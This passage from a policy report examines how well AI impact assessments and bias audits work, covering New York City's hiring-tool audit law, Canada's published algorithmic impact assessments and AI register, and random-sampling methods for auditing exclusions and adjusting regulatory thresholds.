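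For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for warehouses and restaurants.

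Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them needed an audit, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and a work sample 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and applicants would notice no difference. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

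Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law, and give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have withheld a completed audit, sent its notices by email, or posted the documents where outsiders can't find them. The website of an employer with no such tool can look the same as that of one hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

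Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more. Several audit firms interviewed for a companion study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with poor results for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York or only stopped publishing the audit.

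### A regulator that rarely found a problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

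The department had also reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Better reviews would still miss employers that post no audits, which are probably the bigger gap.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could help it determine which employers the law covers. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The 2023 search took place when the law was new and very weakly enforced, so repeating it in 2027 would show much more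 about what the law can achieve.

City agencies face looser rules for their own AI. Another Comptroller report, from August 2026, found that some of the agencies' risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to declare which AI tools they used, according to City & State (2026).

### What the posted audits measure

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law.

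The main result in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

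Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 ratios, or about 2.3%, were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. These percentages can differ so much because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios, and each independently has a 2.3% chance of being low, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will be. The later study also covers more tools and another year.

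Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, women's success rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the software advanced them instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios they could check would be below 0.8. That case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% assuming the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest.

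Some audits didn't use real applicants. In at least one, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Such scores are the same on average for every group, so they provide no evidence about the employer's software.

The audits can't show whether hiring has become fairer. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a better ratio came from better software, different applicants or a different choice of data. The law may have reduced discrimination, but nobody has a good way to measure whether it did.

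### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments must publish their completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, the scored questionnaires that place each system in one of four levels. In February 2021, nearly two years after the directive took effect, only one assessment was public, and the Treasury Board had written it about its own system, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021).

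The number had reached five when Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, members of the board's own staff, evaluated the directive in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They attributed the low number partly to the exemption for systems from before April 2020 and partly to the pandemic, which had diverted staff. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive. The board had taken no disciplinary action under the directive.

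Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the non-profit World Privacy Forum. The Government of Canada's open data portal shows at least three more by November 2025, bringing the total to at least 25. The table lists ten entries from the portal.

| System | Department | Published | Entry last changed |
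|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of vaccination documents in the ArriveCAN app | Public Health Agency | October 2021 | November 2024 |
| Sorting of overseas visitor visa applications | Immigration | January 2022 | January 2025 |
| Visitor record applications | Immigration | October 2022 | February 2025 |
| Privately sponsored refugee applications | Immigration | December 2022 | November 2024 |
| Work permits for young people | Immigration | November 2023 | November 2024 |
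| Knockri staffing pilot | Treasury Board Secretariat | February 2024 | November 2024 |
| AI assistant for the backlog of pay cases | Public Services and Procurement | April 2024 | March 2025 |
| Smartphone app with facial recognition | Border Services Agency | November 2024 | February 2026 |
| Facial recognition for passports | Immigration | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Study permit extensions | Immigration | November 2025 | March 2026 |

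The dates suggest that departments maintain these entries, but not that they reassess the systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says departments must update an assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Yet four of the ten entries, from three departments, last changed on 21 or 22 November 2024, which looks like a bulk edit to the portal. A reader would have to compare old and new copies of each assessment to see whether any answers changed.

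A simple count of published assessments also gives equal weight to systems with very different effects. The Level I tool at Employment and Social Development Canada helps staff close old benefit claims, while the visa and refugee systems affect where people can live.

### How many assessments are missing

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in 42 institutions, 86% of them for internal use. Joanna Redden of Western University had earlier compiled a database of hundreds of federal AI uses, according to Global News.

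The 25 known assessments equal 6% of all 409 systems, or 44% of the 57 or so that aren't for internal use. Neither figure is a compliance rate, because the register includes early projects and tools that don't help decide anything about a person, while the directive also covers simple automated systems that aren't AI. As in New York, the public in Canada can't count the systems that need an assessment. This could be solved if each register entry gave the system's impact level and linked to its assessment, or explained why it didn't need one.

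The Department of National Defence used two AI services to recruit executives without completing an assessment. It said it hadn't needed one because AI didn't make the final hiring decisions. That was a poor reason, since the directive also covers systems that only assist the people who decide. The department may have had a better reason, because the directive then applied only to services for the public and so didn't protect federal employees. Bitar and colleagues later recommended extending the directive to internal services, and in 2024 the Treasury Board published an assessment of its own staffing pilot.

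### What officials and a lawyer say about them

Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved over five years. IT departments wrote many of the early ones, although their staff may know little about law or human rights. His colleague Dawn Hall said that bringing in other specialists had improved the immigration department's assessments. Departments don't have to consult the Treasury Board team, but Deshaies thinks the assessments are stronger when they do. Both officials help run the process, so they aren't neutral judges of it. Kaye's article gives no example of a department changing or dropping a system because of an assessment.

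Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, is a more independent observer. He has criticised the process, but the assessments are his main public source on the software that helps decide his clients' cases. In 2024 the immigration department published an unusually detailed analysis by gender and age alongside its assessment of the work permit tool. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that the tool categorises applicants using factors such as travel history and country of origin.

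A lawyer who knows this can check whether the software treated a client's travel history fairly. This benefit requires the department to publish the assessment, but not to have changed the tool. That fits Selbst's argument that even grudging assessments create a useful record. Kaye reports that Tao called the new openness a breath of fresh air and hoped the department would go further.

Das and colleagues are less impressed by Canadian transparency, though they criticise the register rather than the assessments. They found that the register's entries describe what the technology can do but obscure the judgement and training staff need to use it and the uncertainty they have to handle. A refugee's lawyer, for example, may care more about how long an officer spends on each file than about which company built the software.

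### Privacy assessments, with and without leverage

A 2002 law requires US agencies to write privacy impact assessments. The privacy scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two departments did this when planning to put radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security took privacy more seriously in its planning than the State Department, which strengthened the protections in its electronic passport only after outsiders objected. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the difference mainly to Homeland Security's expert privacy staff and the outside scrutiny it faced. Two departments are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison is useful because the law and the technology were much the same in both.

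A large customer can use an impact assessment to get a vendor to change its product. In 2018 a data protection impact assessment for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security found serious privacy risks in how Microsoft's Office software collected data about its users. The government negotiated with Microsoft, which changed the software, and a follow-up assessment in 2019 found that the changes had dealt with those risks. The 50-person firm could have written an equally good assessment of its document search without getting any changes from the vendor, because losing such a small customer would hardly matter.

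### Trying out the forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether filling in an impact assessment form changes how people think about a product. In one 80-minute class, 38 university students worked in teams, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team completed a template from Canada's government, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information officers. Half the students assessed an imaginary video chatbot for general use, and the rest assessed one that interviewed job applicants.

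The students chose the most urgent of seven issues for their product before and after the exercise, and half changed their answer. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The study had no group that discussed the product without a template, so some of these changes could have come from an hour's discussion with classmates.

The differences between templates are more convincing. All five students who listed stereotyping as a new concern had used Microsoft's template, which includes a question about it. Several who used the American template became worried about children, and only that template includes a question about them. The questions on a form evidently influence which harms people notice. This is a good reason to include important harms explicitly, but assessors may also overlook harms that aren't on the form.

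Students also found weaknesses that could matter in real organisations. Many lacked basic facts about the product, as a company might early on. One student noted that the Canadian form asked whether a procedure existed without specifying what it should contain. Another wanted to see which answers would give a lower risk score. That information could help a designer make a product safer, but a manager could also use it to choose answers just to lower the score.

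The students had no real product to cancel, no customers and no deadline, so the exercise can't show whether companies would act on the concerns the students raised. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed an assessment for a more realistic setting, in which companies and researchers seek access to medical images from the National Health Service. Applicants would discuss possible harms with patients and members of the public, and a committee would consider the assessment before deciding whether to release the images. Applicants would have a strong reason to take part, because the committee could refuse them access. But the institute's report only describes the process and doesn't measure its effect on decisions.

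### The deployments that changed

Across this evidence, two cases clearly link a changed deployment to an assessment or the duty to produce one. One is the Dutch government's use of Office. The other is an employer that told Wright and colleagues it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with Local Law 144.

The New York employer responded to the duty itself rather than to an audit finding. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how it now chooses among them. Its recruiters may be more or less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters. The case became known only because the researchers emailed the employer and it replied, so other employers may have responded to the duty in the same way without telling anyone.

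US agencies retired or rolled back five uses of AI around the April 2026 deadline. These are weaker examples, because the impact assessment was only one of the seven safeguards that agencies needed by then.

Two cases are very few for laws that cover thousands of organisations, but they are not evidence that assessments rarely work. To show that assessments had no effect, a study would have to follow deployments from the first plan to the final decision, preferably alongside similar deployments that needed no assessment. None of the research on New York or Canada did this. Most of it counted documents, and the clearest negative findings are about compliance and enforcement.

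Canada's published assessments also can't show changes that officials made while filling in the form, such as adding a route of appeal, because departments need only publish the final results.

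## Auditing the scheme and moving its lines

A new scheme can avoid the gaps in New York's and Canada's data if deployers keep records from the first day. Catching up later is hard. Even after more than fifty years of NEPA, Zapatka and Landau had only thin data from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and the commission that licenses gas pipelines. They recommended that all agencies publish their exclusion decisions. In 2009, the Department of Energy adopted a policy of posting its documented exclusions online, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's 2010 guidance.

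### Records from the first day

| Record | When the deployer makes it | What it lets the regulator check |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry for each excluded deployment | Before launch | Whether the exclusion really covers harmless uses |
| Number of people affected | Before launch, then yearly | Whether deployers crowd below a threshold |
| Tier, and the reason for any change of tier | At screening and at each change | Whether labels drift downwards |
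| First design, and what changed after the assessment | Before launch | Whether assessments affect anything |
| Incidents, complaints and overruled outputs | As they happen | Whether the tier was too low |

The last row follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where a person overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Overrides are especially useful because they appear long before anyone sues, and a rise from 3% to 15% in the share of outputs that officials reverse shows that something has changed.

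Firms keep the register entries for exclusions themselves, so a regulator has no list to sample from. Each firm could report its number of excluded deployments once a year. The regulator could then number all the deployments, pick some at random and ask only the firms that run them for the entries.

### Checking 300 of 9,000

Suppose 9,000 firms use the exclusion for document search. Inspectors visit 300 of them, chosen at random, and look for tools that have leaked private files or influenced decisions about staff. If each visit takes a day, the audit needs one to two full-time inspectors for a year.

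If the inspector checks 300 random firms and finds no harmful deployments, there could still be some among the 9,000 firms. If 1% of firms had harmful deployments, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, or 90 firms. Dividing three by the number of firms checked gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

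If the inspector finds three harmful deployments, 1% becomes the best estimate instead of the upper bound. The 95% upper bound rises to about 2.6%, or roughly 230 firms.

If the audit finds three harmful deployments, the regulator would do better to find out what they had in common than to abolish the exclusion. Abolishing it would require a short assessment from all 9,000 firms, which would cost $18 million at $2,000 each. If each harmful deployment causes $500,000 of harm and a short assessment averts 10% of it, the assessments would avert $4.5 million of harm with 90 harmful deployments and $11.5 million with 230. If all three firms had connected the tool to a shared mailbox that the personnel department also used, the regulator could add that to the circumstances that cancel the exclusion and write to the other firms.

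These figures assume that inspectors recognise every harmful deployment. If they miss half of them, a clean sample is consistent with up to 180 harmful deployments instead of 90. The audit also misses firms that never reported their deployments, so the regulator should compare the reports with vendors' customer lists.

### Sampling the dangerous part more heavily

A regulator learns little about a small group from a simple random sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 firms are medical practices, where the search might have included patient files by mistake. The sample of 300 would include only about 33 of these practices.

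| Group | Checked in a simple random sample | Harmful cases a clean result could hide | Checked in an equal split | Harmful cases a clean result could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 medical practices | 33 | About 90 | 150 | About 20 |
| 8,000 other firms | 267 | About 90 | 150 | About 160 |

The equal split is better if a leak from a medical practice does much more harm than a leak elsewhere. If a medical leak costs $5 million, the earlier break-even calculation allows harmful deployments in only 0.4% of practices, or four. Even if 150 visits found no harmful deployments, 20 practices could still have them, so the regulator would have to visit several hundred more or remove medical practices from the exclusion.

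With an equal split, the regulator has to calculate each group's rate separately. If it finds three harmful cases among the 150 medical practices it audits, it can estimate about 20 in that whole group, but it can't infer anything about the other 8,000 firms.

### An audit of oil and gas exclusions

In 2005 Congress created five exclusions for oil and gas work on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management used them almost 6,900 times in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, mostly for drilling permits. GAO examined a random sample of 215 decisions. *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (Gaffigan, 2011), testimony to Congress on the results, lists six types of legal violation, including approving several wells with one document and drilling after a five-year limit had passed. GAO also found that officials in 85% of the sampled field offices had failed to follow the bureau's guidance, most often by not adequately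 justifying the exclusion.

GAO warned that its sample couldn't be generalised to all 6,900 decisions, so the audit doesn't show what share of them were wrong. It mostly checked whether officials had followed the rules and didn't measure damage at the wells. Bureau officials thought fuller reviews would probably have led to the same approvals, but Gaffigan replied that the locations and conditions might have been different. An AI regulator should choose a sample that lets it estimate how often decisions are wrong, and should test the software as well as review the paperwork.

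GAO found what looked like honest mistakes under a confusing new law, and no deliberate evasion. It recommended clearer guidance, standard checklists and a plan for oversight, and the department in charge agreed. The bureau issued new instructions in May 2010, but an oil and gas trade association sued. In August 2011 a federal court blocked the instructions nationwide because the bureau hadn't followed the procedure for making regulations. GAO's page for the original report, *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009), now lists all three recommendations as closed and not implemented.

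An AI law should state who can narrow an exclusion, and by what procedure, when an audit finds a problem with it. Otherwise the regulator may announce a sensible correction and lose in court.

### Assessments that never find anything

Some categories will turn out to be in too high a tier. Suppose 400 shops spend a total of $800,000 a year on short assessments of chatbots that only answer questions about opening hours and delivery, and none of the assessments finds a problem. Scarlett encourages US agencies to look for such patterns in their past assessments and base new exclusions on them. An agency can also use its experience to loosen a limit in an existing exclusion, such as a maximum length of 20 miles.

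But the 400 shops may have all copied the same reassuring paragraph into their assessments. Before excluding the category, the regulator should test a random 100 of the chatbots itself. If it finds no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harmful share is 3%. An exclusion would then be reasonable, because 3% is below the 4% limit calculated earlier for bad cases that cost $500,000.

### Warning signs between audits

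A regulator can look for other problems in the records every month. Each sign of a problem could have an innocent explanation, so the regulator should check it before taking other action.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check | Response if the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many employers just below 16,000 applicants and few just above | Small employers are more common, though this wouldn't cause a sudden drop | Compare reported numbers with vendors' bills | Fine false reports; if the numbers are true, make the duty rise in smaller steps |
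| A run of moves to lower tiers | The definition has narrowed | Have outsiders classify a sample without seeing the labels | Restore the tiers and require an independent signature |
| Identical text | The employers use the same product in the same way | Visit some of them | Return the assessments and require test results |
| No design ever changes | Deployers fix problems before they write, or the uses are harmless | Read the dated first designs and test a sample | Require fixes for the harms found, and give someone the power to refuse |

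The regulator should decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to prompt a check. The UK government's plan for monitoring its new solar threshold shows why. According to Hansard, Earl Russell, an opposition peer, said the impact assessment planned to monitor whether projects were clustering below 100 megawatts. The minister replied that the government would track the number and size of applications and the cost and time of getting consent. Neither said how much clustering would lead the government to reconsider the threshold. Several early projects are already just below it. Without an agreed number, officials can always say the evidence is too weak.

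### Ways to move a line

| Method | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Canada's directive, every two years | The old rule stays |
| Delegated power to change a number | The European Commission and the EU's compute threshold | The old number stays |
| Expiry date | Five-year limits in the US oil and gas exclusions | The exclusion stops applying |
| Monitoring for clustering | The UK's solar threshold | The old number stays |

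Canada's directive also lets the government's chief information officer order a review at any time. Under the 2010 US guidance, agencies were to review their exclusions every seven years, starting with the oldest or the potentially most harmful. But the guidance allowed for the possibility that agencies might lack the staff, and they could keep using an exclusion if its review was late. A seven-year interval would also be too long for AI.

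A delegated power can change a threshold faster than new legislation can, but only if someone uses it, as the EU's compute threshold shows. The UK minister changed the solar threshold by order, without a new act of Parliament, but the old threshold had been in place for 17 years. A law that delegates this power could also require the regulator to publish a decision on each threshold every two years, with reasons, even if the threshold stays the same.

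Only an expiry date puts pressure on the regulator to act. Three of the five oil and gas exclusions had one. For example, one covered a new well in a developed field only if the plan or study that had considered such drilling was less than five years old when drilling began. This approach would suit AI well, because evidence about old software becomes less relevant. The wells drilled after this limit show that someone also has to check the dates, which a digital register could do automatically.

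An exclusion may expire because the regulator is short of staff, even though the evidence for it is still good. All 9,000 firms would then owe assessments, at a cost of $18 million. The law could reduce this risk by ending an expired exclusion for new deployments first and giving existing deployments another year.

### How much evidence should move a number

Audits can replace the guesses in the break-even formula. The threshold of 16,000 applicants is based on the assumption that 2% of hiring screens have a serious defect. If inspectors test 200 screens and find serious defects in six, or 3%, the formula gives a threshold of about 10,700.

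However, with only six defects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%, which corresponds to thresholds from about 29,000 applicants down to 5,000. The old threshold is well within that range, so the regulator should keep it and continue testing. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from 2% would take roughly 1,000 tests. A rule against moving a threshold until the evidence clearly contradicts it would spare employers a new threshold after every audit.

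Employers have good reasons to want stable rules, since even a change that relaxes them costs money to learn about. The Regulatory Policy Committee reports an estimate that businesses would spend £0.3 million a year familiarising themselves with the UK's planning changes. It also asked whether local councils had the staff and expertise to handle the additional solar applications they would receive under the higher threshold.

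The UK let projects already under way stay in the old procedure, but some developers wanted to switch. In the list from Frankham X Alpaca Communications, two projects, of 98 and 100 megawatts, began under the national procedure and have moved or plan to move to the local one. When Canada tightened its directive in April 2023, it gave departments a year to meet several new requirements for existing systems and six months for new ones.

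An AI law could announce each new threshold a year ahead and let existing deployments keep their tier until their next material change, or for two years at most. These delays should not apply when an exclusion is hurting people. For example, if an audit finds that a search tool is exposing medical files, the regulator should be able to suspend that product's exclusion the same day.

### Whether every revision loosens the rules

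Many recent revisions have reduced duties. The Council on Environmental Quality presented its 2026 guidance on exclusions as part of the president's deregulatory agenda, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado dropped its assessments. Canada is a partial exception. Its government's 2024 text would add testing for accuracy and human rights infringements, and would require a summary of each system's fairness and effectiveness before launch. But it would also remove the duty to release government-owned source code.

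Some loosening is justified, as it was for the 50-megawatt solar line. But firms know what each assessment costs them and can lobby for relief, while people harmed by an excluded deployment may not know that the exclusion exists. Official guidance can add to this imbalance. In 2010, US agencies were told to delete or narrow exclusions that regularly covered potentially harmful actions, and to widen any that were too narrow to be useful. Scarlett's guidance kept the advice on widening but omitted the advice on harm.

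A legislature can make revisions fairer by requiring the same evidence for moving a line in either direction. With each proposal, the regulator would publish its latest estimates of how many harmful deployments the scheme misses and how many assessments are unnecessary. A proposal to raise the hiring threshold from 16,000 to 25,000 applicants would have to include the number of defective screens inspectors had found between those sizes.
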